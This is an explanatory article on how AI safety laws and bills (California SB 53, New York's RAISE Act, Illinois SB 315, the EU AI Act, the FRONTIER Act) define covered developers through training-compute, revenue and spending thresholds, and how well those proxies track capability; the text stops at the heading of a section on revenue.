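# How the legal definition of a covered AI developer shapes who bears safety obligations

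## How a law decides which AI developers it covers

A coverage definition is the part of a law that determines which people or companies its duties apply to. Laws on the safety of advanced AI mostly place their duties on developers, the companies that train AI models, and identify those developers by how much computation went into a model and how much money the company earns or spends. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, the European Union has one with a different structure, and members of the US Congress have proposed several more. A company outside the definition has no duties under such a law, however dangerous its model may be, though general law on negligence or fraud may still apply to it.

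Statutes assign duties in two steps. A definitions section near the beginning gives a term a fixed meaning, and later operative sections attach obligations to that term, usually with the word "shall". In California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), one operative section begins "A large frontier developer shall" and requires a published safety document. To find out whether that sentence binds a particular company, a reader must check the definition of "large frontier developer", then the definition of "frontier developer" on which it depends, and then any further definitions that one relies on. These definitions largely displace the ordinary meaning of the words, so a large company that develops AI at what engineers would call the frontier may still not be a large frontier developer under the law.

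Legislators can therefore change which developers a law covers without changing the duties it imposes, as they did in the last weeks of SB 53's passage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, lists the amendments that had narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. One removed foundation models below the compute threshold. Another raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, so a frontier developer with revenue of $300 million no longer counted as large.

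### SB 53's chain of definitions

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, replaced a broader bill, SB 1047, that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and its main duties took effect on January 1, 2026. The text, which the document archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines the developers it covers through four terms, each of which depends on the one before.

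The act's chain of definitions begins with "foundation model", which means an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A program built only to forecast the weather would probably not qualify, however large its training run, because its output is not general. Developing a foundation model does not by itself give a company any duties under the act.

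A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Because the term describes a model, it also creates no duty until the act connects that model to a person.

That connection comes with "frontier developer", a person who has trained a frontier model or has begun to train one. The definition extends to a person who "intends to use" enough computation, so a company becomes a frontier developer on the first day of a run that it plans to take past 10^26 operations, months before a finished model exists. Four main duties attach at this point:

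- When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, the developer publishes a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use.
- It reports critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
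- It makes no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, which the act defines by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property.
- It does not retaliate against safety staff who report such dangers.

A company must issue a transparency report only if it releases its frontier model to third parties. A company that trains a frontier model and keeps it for its own use must still report incidents.

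A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. It has all the obligations of a frontier developer, and it must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and review it every year. It must summarize its risk assessments in its transparency reports. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule, and run an anonymous channel for employees' warnings.

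The penalty clause narrows the act's reach further than the definitions do. It allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only against large frontier developers, those above the revenue line. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under the clause. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), a guide for businesses, gives the $1 million figure without mentioning that it applies only to large developers. Smaller developers do face some enforcement over retaliation, because an employee who suffers it can sue any frontier developer and recover attorney's fees.

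The law uses "catastrophic risk" to mean risk from frontier models in its sections on transparency and incident reports, but risk from foundation models generally in its sections on whistleblowers. It therefore protects an employee of a frontier developer who warns about one of the company's smaller models, although the company has no duty to report an incident with that model.

### The parts of a coverage definition

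Legislators first choose which role the law covers. SB 53 covers those who train models but not those who merely use them. Colorado's SB 205, a 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, extended developers' duties to anyone who intentionally and substantially modifies an AI system, as MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* describes. Legislators then decide what to measure and over what period, where to set the threshold, whose figures to add together, whom to exempt and who may change the definition later.

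A law must define the quantity it measures as carefully as it sets the threshold. "Revenue" in SB 53 means annual gross revenue from any source, so a retailer's grocery sales would count if the retailer also trained a frontier model. The federal FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, uses spending for its upper tiers. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts amounts that a company pays or incurs for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company treats them in its accounts. Without that last provision, two companies with the same AI spending could fall on different sides of the threshold because they accounted for it differently.

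When a definition has two thresholds, the companies it covers depend on whether they must pass both or only one. SB 53's top tier requires a company to pass both the compute threshold and the revenue threshold, so a software company with $50 billion in revenue and no frontier model has no obligations under the act. If passing either threshold were enough, that company would be covered.

The measurement period determines when a growing company enters a tier. Under SB 53, a frontier developer that first passes $500 million in revenue during 2026 becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2027, because the law counts revenue from the preceding year. Until then it stays in the lower tier, however much it earns. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act uses a 36-month period. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a company enters the bill's large tier once it has spent at least $1 billion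 on AI development over that period and has also taken in over $50 million. SB 53's compute test has no measurement period. A person who "has trained" a frontier model is a frontier developer, and the law sets no date on which that status lapses.

Affiliate rules keep a company from appearing smaller than the corporate group it belongs to. SB 53 counts the revenue of any person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, whether directly or through intermediaries. A laboratory with $20 million in sales and a parent company with $5 billion therefore exceeds the revenue threshold. The revenue of a minority investor without control is not counted, however much it has invested. The rule applies only to revenue, because the compute threshold refers to what "the person" has used.

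A law can exempt organizations in a separate section or through the wording of another definition, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does both. One section exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI, along with Empire AI, a research computing consortium. The act's definition of "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which appears to exclude government bodies without mentioning them. Another section limits the act to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

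The last component is the power to amend the definition. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments in 2025 removed that power and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes each year, which only the Legislature can adopt. The department took public comments until June 1, 2026, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists its first recommendations as due on January 1, 2027.

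In practice, the developer is the first to apply the definition. SB 53 contains no register of frontier developers and no procedure for an official to declare a company covered, so each company determines its own status, and the Attorney General can contest the answer in court. New York's law goes further by requiring large frontier developers, its top tier, to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the office publishes a list of those that have filed. Illinois legislators copied the idea in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which, in the version the state Senate passed, contains a similar filing duty and public list.

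Both texts set a penalty of $1,000 a day for a person who operates a "large frontier model" without a current filing, but neither defines the term. The drafters presumably meant a frontier model that belongs to a large frontier developer, but a court would have to infer that meaning.

### Proxies, over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Legislators want to regulate developers whose models could cause great harm. Nobody can measure that potential directly when a company needs to know whether the law applies to it, so the definitions use a measurable proxy.

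A height rule at a fairground works the same way. A ride operator wants to keep off anyone the safety bar will not hold. Testing every visitor in the seat would take all day, so an attendant turns away everyone under 140 centimeters. The rule is over-inclusive, meaning it covers people who do not pose the problem, because it keeps off some short, sturdy adults who would be safe. It is also under-inclusive, because it lets on some tall, thin children who could slip out from under the bar. Raising the minimum to 150 centimeters would stop more of the thin children but also turn away more of the sturdy adults.

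The operator could also measure weight. A ban on people who are both short and light would let the sturdy adults ride, but it would still admit the tall, thin children and might admit some others whom the height rule used to stop. A ban on anyone who is short or light would catch the thin children but also keep off more people who would have been safe. An "and" test therefore reduces over-inclusion at the risk of more under-inclusion, and an "or" test does the reverse.

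SB 53's top tier is an "and" test, so it tends to cover too few developers, a gap the California Legislature accepted on purpose. The act's findings, as reproduced by AGORA, state an aim of not "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A later finding acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

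*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a Reason Foundation commentary broadly favorable to the act, argues that a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations will become a less accurate measure of capability over time. As training methods improve, developers will be able to build equally powerful models with less computation and so stay below the threshold, while older, less efficient models remain above it. The threshold would then be both under-inclusive and over-inclusive.

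How much a coverage error matters depends on what the law requires of the developers it covers. A harmless developer wrongly included in SB 53's lower tier mainly has to publish a short report and take some care about incidents. If a law required government approval before release, the same mistake could delay a product for months.

SB 53 also gives some indication of why legislators accept proxies. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what the department must consider in its yearly review, including whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A developer can estimate compute in advance because it plans its training run, but outsiders have trouble checking the figure. Revenue is simple to determine for a company with ordinary accounts. A model's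 actual danger would probably be the hardest of the three to determine before training, because much of the evidence arrives only afterward.

### The laws and bills in December 2026

The three state laws use nearly the same chain of definitions and differ more in their duties and dates. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and signed an amendment rewriting it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended definitions follow California's almost word for word. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois law's most notable addition is a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers.

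The EU's AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market. Heavier duties apply if the model has "systemic risk", which the act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider can dispute the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk. The systemic-risk tier has no revenue condition.

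| Instrument | Date | Status in December 2026 | Main coverage test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | In force since January 1, 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; top tier also needs revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 | As in California, for models with a link to New York |
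| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027, with many duties from 2028 | As in California |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Adopted 2024 | Applying since August 2, 2025 | Provider of a general-purpose model; systemic risk presumed above 10^25 operations |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Introduced July 2026, since revised | Proposed | July version: more than 10^26 operations; upper tiers set mainly by AI development spending |
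| MONITOR Act (US Senate) | 2026 | Proposed | Developers of advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act (US Congress) | 2026 | Discussion draft | Developers of frontier AI |

The FRONTIER Act is the federal proposal most similar to the state laws. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), it starts from the same 10^26 operations, then sets two higher tiers, "large" and "very large", based on how much a company and its affiliates have spent on AI. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, said the bill focuses on "only the handful of companies" with the most powerful models (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since produced a revised version. In "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026),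 the newsletter Transformer compared that version with two other proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse. Supporters would then have to reintroduce these proposals in the next Congress, where they could also rewrite the definitions.

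## Training compute as the test

California, New York, Illinois and the EU all start by measuring the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts its training data well. Each adjustment takes a predictable amount of multiplication and addition. The total measures the work that went into a model rather than what the model can do, and most arguments about compute thresholds concern how closely the two match.

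### Why legislators chose compute

In the summer of 2023, two Washington research centers held workshops on how a law might define frontier AI, and technical staff from Microsoft and OpenAI contributed. Toner and Fist, who wrote up the discussions, explained why training compute is an attractive test. Models of a given type tend to be more capable when trained with more compute, so new abilities are likely to appear first in the largest training runs. Compute is also fairly easy to define and measure.

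A developer also knows its training compute months ahead, since it chooses the size of the model and the amount of data before it reserves the chips. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular relationships between the compute and data used to train a model and its error in predicting text. Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that these laws let a regulator roughly estimate a model's ability from its inputs alone.

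Large training runs are so expensive that a high compute threshold exempts small companies even if the law doesn't mention them. Figures in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a forecast from a nonprofit research institute, allow a rough estimate of the cost. Nvidia's H100 chip performs at most about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, and training runs achieve 20 to 60 percent of that maximum. At 40 percent, a run of 10^26 operations would need about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days. Buying them, with servers and networking, would cost between $0.7 billion and $1.4 billion. Renting them at an assumed $2 per chip-hour would cost about $140 million.

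This protection weakens as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that chip performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, the $140 million run would cost about $42 million three years later, but the legal threshold would not have changed.

### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

The number 10^26 comes from *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order required companies to report to the federal government on models that took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" to train, a phrase that California's legislators later reused. It set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. The cluster threshold is a speed, while the model thresholds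 are total operations, and people often confuse the two because they abbreviate both as "FLOPs". A cluster running constantly at 10^20 operations per second would take about 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations.

Biden's officials meant the Secretary of Commerce to replace these numbers after consultation, as Caputo describes, but President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. By then, SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, had already used the 10^26 threshold. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), the bill's sponsors later added a requirement that the compute cost at least $100 million, because critics expected falling prices to bring ordinary models over the threshold. SB 53 kept 10^26 without the cost condition.

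New York's RAISE Act also began with a $100 million cost condition and covered some distilled models. The March 2026 amendments removed both the condition and the coverage of distilled models, according to *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Illinois adopted the same 10^26 threshold, as did a House discussion draft called the Great American AI Act.

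Supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended its threshold of 10^26 operations as a rough way to capture the generation after GPT-4, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recount. No experiment had identified that number as the point where models become dangerous. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold was about five times that amount, and no model on the market had reached it. The people who wrote the rules admitted that the rules were an imperfect starting point, according to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, a wire story from September 2024. Critics called the number arbitrary, and one of them, the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, asked what would happen if curing cancer turned out to need a model that large.

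The EU's threshold of 10^25 is about half of GPT-4's estimated compute, so its systemic-risk tier included models already in use, while the American threshold applied only to future ones. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 added a lower threshold, 10^23, as an indication that a model is general-purpose. The model must also be able to generate text, speech, images or video, so a weather-forecasting model above 10^23 would not normally qualify. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, leaves the threshold to a decree, which sets it at 10^26 and adds conditions about how advanced and how risky the system is.

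### Estimating a model's training compute

A short formula gives a good estimate for most language models:

C = 6ND

Here C is the total number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes in training. For each token, the model performs two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

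Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches Epoch AI's figure. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N then counts only those active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, it used about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, well under the EU's threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model in the systemic-risk tier.

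Now take a hypothetical model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

This model is far above the EU's threshold but just below 10^26, so on this count its developer is not a frontier developer in California. Suppose the developer then improves the model with reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good answers, using 10 percent as much compute as the original run. The total rises to 1.056 × 10^26 and the developer is covered, as it would be with only 5 percent.

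Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and the share of their capacity that the run used. Outsiders often don't have any of these figures. When a company publishes too little, Epoch AI infers compute from a model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch AI checked this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, incorrectly placing it above the EU's threshold.

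Regulators mostly have to rely on the compute figures that developers report. Neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical means of checking those figures, according to an April 2026 survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Cloud companies' billing records show how many chip-hours a customer used and could serve as a partial check, but they do not cover a developer that trains in its own data center.

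### What counts toward the total

The formula describes one uninterrupted training run on a fixed body of text, but development has become more complicated. When governments first adopted compute thresholds, experts assumed that about 99 percent of a model's training compute went into pretraining, the initial stage of learning from a huge body of text. By mid-2025, industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 percent of the total, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, who list several uses of compute that a legislature could reasonably count or leave out. The hypothetical model is within 4 × 10^24 operations of the threshold, so that choice could determine which side it falls on.

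**Reinforcement learning.** SB 53 includes reinforcement learning in the compute count but leaves open which parts of the process count. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many trial answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters based on the scores. If writing the answers took 7 percent of the original compute and the adjustments took 3 percent, counting only the adjustments would leave the hypothetical model at 9.9 × 10^25, still outside the law. The more natural reading of SB 53 counts both, because reinforcement learning requires both.

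**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models. Suppose a larger model with a trillion active parameters generates 5 trillion tokens to train the hypothetical model on. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 10^25 operations, enough to cross the threshold. An explanatory recital in the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count, but SB 53 does not mention it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the further possibility of counting the compute used to train the larger model. That would bring in many small models whose own training used very little compute.

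**Failed runs and experiments.** Long training runs often fail and have to be restarted from a saved copy. If the developer has to repeat 5 percent of the work, its chips will have performed about 1.01 × 10^26 operations, though only 9.6 × 10^25 of them contributed to the finished model. Counting experiments would raise the total far more. OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. SB 53 refers to the "original training run", which seems to exclude experiments.

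**Continual learning.** A future model might keep learning while people use it, and legislators would have to decide whether ordinary use counts as training. If it did, the hypothetical model would cross 10^26 operations after processing about 5 trillion more tokens, and a widely used chatbot would process that many quickly. Almost every popular model would eventually qualify, whatever its ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law might instead distinguish periods when the parameters change a lot from periods when they change little, but they doubt anyone could draw that boundary cleanly.

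A developer might use a covered model to discover a more efficient architecture, then train a new model with it for less than 10^26 operations. The new model would owe its ability partly to the covered one, but its total would include none of the earlier compute. To count that compute, someone would have to decide how much of the discovery was due to the AI rather than the human researchers. The problem was mostly hypothetical when Ball and Ramakrishnan described it in July 2025. By October 2026, the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

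Ball and Ramakrishnan worried that states would answer these questions differently, so that the same model would be covered in one state and exempt in another. The three state laws now share nearly the same wording, which makes open conflict less likely, but three attorneys general and three sets of courts could still interpret it differently. The disputes will not matter for most developers, because a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations is covered under any of these methods and one trained with 10^24 is exempt under nearly all of them. They matter to developers close to the threshold, who also have a reason to choose the most favorable method.

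### How many models exceed each threshold

Epoch AI's published list names 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Researchers compiled it by checking recent releases from companies with enough chips to train such a model, the top scorers on common tests, and the most-downloaded large models. They could not rule out 22 more, though they believed these were below the threshold. The list runs only to mid-2025, so the total by December 2026 must be considerably higher.

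The 33 models came from 12 developers, including Aramco, Huawei and Mistral as well as the large American companies. Only xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26 (marked as speculative), had estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run. In May 2025, Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that met the Commission's threshold of 10^23, though some would not be general-purpose.

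The same May 2025 study forecast how many models would pass 10^26. The researchers first projected the size of each year's largest training run from hardware spending, chip performance per dollar and run length. They then assumed that other models would be distributed below the largest much as they had been since 2010, sampled models from that distribution, and counted those above the threshold. Three scenarios differed in how much companies would spend, how many models they would release, and how many of those would come close to the largest.

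| Scenario | Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

These totals include only "notable" models, such as those that set records or attract many citations, and they treat all versions built on one training run as a single model. A regulator that counted each version separately would count many more. Raising the threshold would help for a while. In the median scenario, models above 10^27 appear about a year later than those above 10^26, but they still number more than 100 by 2030.

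But a law's burden depends on the number of developers, which the forecast does not estimate. At the 2025 list's ratio of nearly three models per developer, 235 models would mean around 85 developers. That crude guess is well above the five to ten American firms that Ball and Ramakrishnan place at the frontier.

Whether 235 models would be too many depends on what legislators mean by "frontier". Toner and Fist distinguish two meanings that people often conflate, the most advanced models at any given time and all models above a certain level of risk. A threshold that 235 models exceed has failed if the law is meant to cover only the most advanced. If it is meant to cover dangerous models, the number alone doesn't show that the threshold is too low, because a model does not become safer when competitors overtake it. A model trained with 10^26 operations in 2030 will probably be more capable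 than one trained with as many in 2025, because training methods will have improved. SB 53's findings contain both ideas, since they spare companies behind the frontier but concede that these companies' models may become dangerous.

### Better training methods

The forecast assumes that a given amount of training compute yields the same ability every year, but developers keep finding ways to get more from it. Researchers estimate the rate of improvement by choosing a level of performance and tracking the least training compute any model needed to reach it each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of a tenfold reduction each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. At the tenfold rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations in December 2026 would take 10^25 a year later. At a twofold rate, it would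 take 5 × 10^25, which is also below the American threshold.

Other estimates vary widely. The standard older figure, from data for 2012 to 2023, was a threefold reduction each year in the compute needed to reach a given capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a 16-fold to 60-fold yearly reduction for 2023 to 2025. The estimates differ partly because few companies disclose their training compute, so adding one model to a small sample can sharply change the trend. Developers also tune models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. The exact rate is uncertain, but even at the older estimate, a fixed threshold would be out of date within a few years.

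Small developers may not benefit as much as these averages suggest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They retrained small models with individual innovations removed and surveyed the literature for other innovations. Known innovations explained less than a 100-fold gain at small scales. Much of the remainder seems to come from methods that help more as training runs get larger. In one of their comparisons, described by Epoch AI, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16.

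If that pattern holds at much larger scales, a company far below the threshold cannot match the leaders' results just by borrowing their methods, and compute is a better guide to capability than the averages imply. But the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, so applying them to models near 10^26 requires a lot of extrapolation. They also left out gains from better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the recent progress.

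### Compute spent at the time of use

A developer can also improve a model's answers without adding to its training compute, by having it use more compute on each question. "Reasoning" models do this by writing out long intermediate steps before they answer. For the 400-billion-parameter model, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 8 × 10^14 operations, and one with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as many.

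OpenAI introduced this approach with o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, the same month Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The smaller model, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Epoch AI estimates that its training compute was below 10^25 FLOP, so it probably fell short of the EU's threshold too. Its performance contradicted the assumption behind both thresholds, that a model trained with so little compute would be well behind the best. Nobody has shown that o1-mini could have caused a catastrophe, and its skill at mathematics is not evidence that it could.

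Larger models followed the same pattern. Epoch AI estimates that new methods of reinforcement learning for reasoning let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. For example, $2 million of later training could make a $20 million pretraining run as good as a $200 million one. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but was better at coding and many other tasks. Most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, or less than about 6 × 10^25 operations by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4. A law with a threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed them, including some from the companies it was written for.

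More training compute did not guarantee a better model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4's developer pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

In a more recent case, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the strongest open-weight model on an index of hacking ability in October 2026, matching the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The published comparison does not include training compute, so GLM-5.3 may well be above the threshold of 10^26 operations. Still, given the short lag, a model below the threshold could soon follow. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, an ability that first took 3 × 10^26 operations would take about 8.6 × 10^25 six and a half months later. If efficiency only doubles each year,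 the later model would still need about 2 × 10^26 operations and would be covered.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares three compute-based regimes, in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, none of which attached any obligation to compute spent when a model is used. The paper gives the example of an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts. Adding the compute spent during use to the legal total would create a new difficulty, because that amount depends on how customers use the model, which the developer cannot know before training.

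Training compute still matters. When Caputo wrote in January 2025, several companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs, and he warned that laws based on training compute might become less effective if capability no longer came from scale. In September that year, Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary. It argued that companies had been able to expand reinforcement learning with little compute only because it started so small, and that they would soon need larger training budgets again. SB 53 counts the later stages of training toward the legal total, so if Epoch AI is right, the biggest developers will be above 10^26 operations whichever stage uses the compute.

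### Compute as a first filter

Most defenders of compute thresholds accept these objections and argue for a more limited use. They would use a threshold to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and other evidence to decide how to treat them. Ansari considers training compute inadequate on its own but useful as a pre-screen. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that courts could also treat high training compute as one indication that a developer should have foreseen harm.

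After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on regulating frontier AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) responded in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that thresholds are "often imperfect but necessary tools". They recommended that legislators be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as its numerical value. Toner and Fist had suggested combining compute with a model's results on tests of dangerous abilities, or with how widely people use it.

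Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer to regulate companies by their total spending on AI, but they acknowledge that nobody has devised a better property of models to measure than training compute. Defining covered models by their dangerous abilities would be more precise, but researchers still disagree about how to measure those abilities. The abilities may also appear only during training, after the developer needed to know its duties.

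The EU's law comes closest to using compute as a first filter, because passing 10^25 creates only a presumption, which other evidence can overturn. The low number suits this design, because a first filter should miss few dangerous models even if it catches many harmless ones. The 10^26 thresholds in California, New York and Illinois don't work this way, because no official later examines the model to decide whether the law should cover its developer. Test results don't change a company's duties, even if they show that a model at 1.1 × 10^26 is weak or that one at 9 × 10^25 is dangerous.

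## Revenue, training cost and research spending as the test

Most American laws and bills that use a compute threshold also set a financial condition. Legislators and their advisers have proposed three measures: the cost of the computation that went into a model, the company's revenue, and its spending on AI research. The amounts range from $50 million to $10 billion, and what is counted and over what period varies.

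| Law or proposal | What counts | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Cost of the computation for one model | Over $100 million | Priced when training begins |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Cost of the computation for all of a developer's frontier models | Over $100 million | No limit |
| SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Gross revenue, with affiliates | Over $500 million | Preceding calendar year |
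| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute | Spending on advanced, general AI research | Over $1 billion | Prior calendar year, or planned for the current one |
| FRONTIER Act of July 2026, large tier | Gross revenue and AI spending, with affiliates | Over $50 million and at least $1 billion | Preceding 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act of July 2026, very large tier | The same | Over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Preceding 36 months |

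### Training cost

SB 1047 covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computation cost more than $100 million. The developer had to value the computation at average cloud computing prices when training began, regardless of what it had paid. Salaries, data and earlier experiments did not count toward the $100 million.

Measuring training cost at market prices treats developers that own their chips the same as those that rent. An owner that bought its chips years earlier may record a low cost for a training run, while a renter records the full price. Under SB 1047, both would have multiplied their chip-hours by the same market rate, and could have done so before training began.

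SB 1047 left the developer to reasonably assess the price of computing power, which cloud companies set differently for short and long contracts. A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the bill would have applied, but at $1.40 the same run costs $98 million and the developer would have had no duties under the bill.

A cost condition also raises the effective compute threshold as chips improve. At the rate of improvement Epoch AI reports, the $140 million run would cost less than $100 million within a year, and after three years a developer could perform about 2.4 × 10^26 operations for $100 million. SB 1047 would also have increased the dollar amount with inflation. The condition therefore addressed critics' worry that cheap computing would bring ordinary models under the bill. But the law would also have stopped covering models of a given size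 while better training methods were making models of that size more capable.

Newsom wrote in his veto message that the focus on expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be equally dangerous.

New York's legislature used the same $100 million differently in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. That version applied to a "large developer", a person who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on the computation for such models. An ordinary model counted as a frontier model only if its computation cost more than $100 million, so any company that had trained one already met the spending test. The total mattered only for companies whose frontier models were all distilled, since a distilled model counted once its computation cost more than $5 million. A company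 that had made three distilled models for $30 million each would have spent $90 million and would not have been covered. A fourth would have brought its total to $120 million and made it a large developer. The bill set no period for this spending, so a company's total could never fall.

### Revenue

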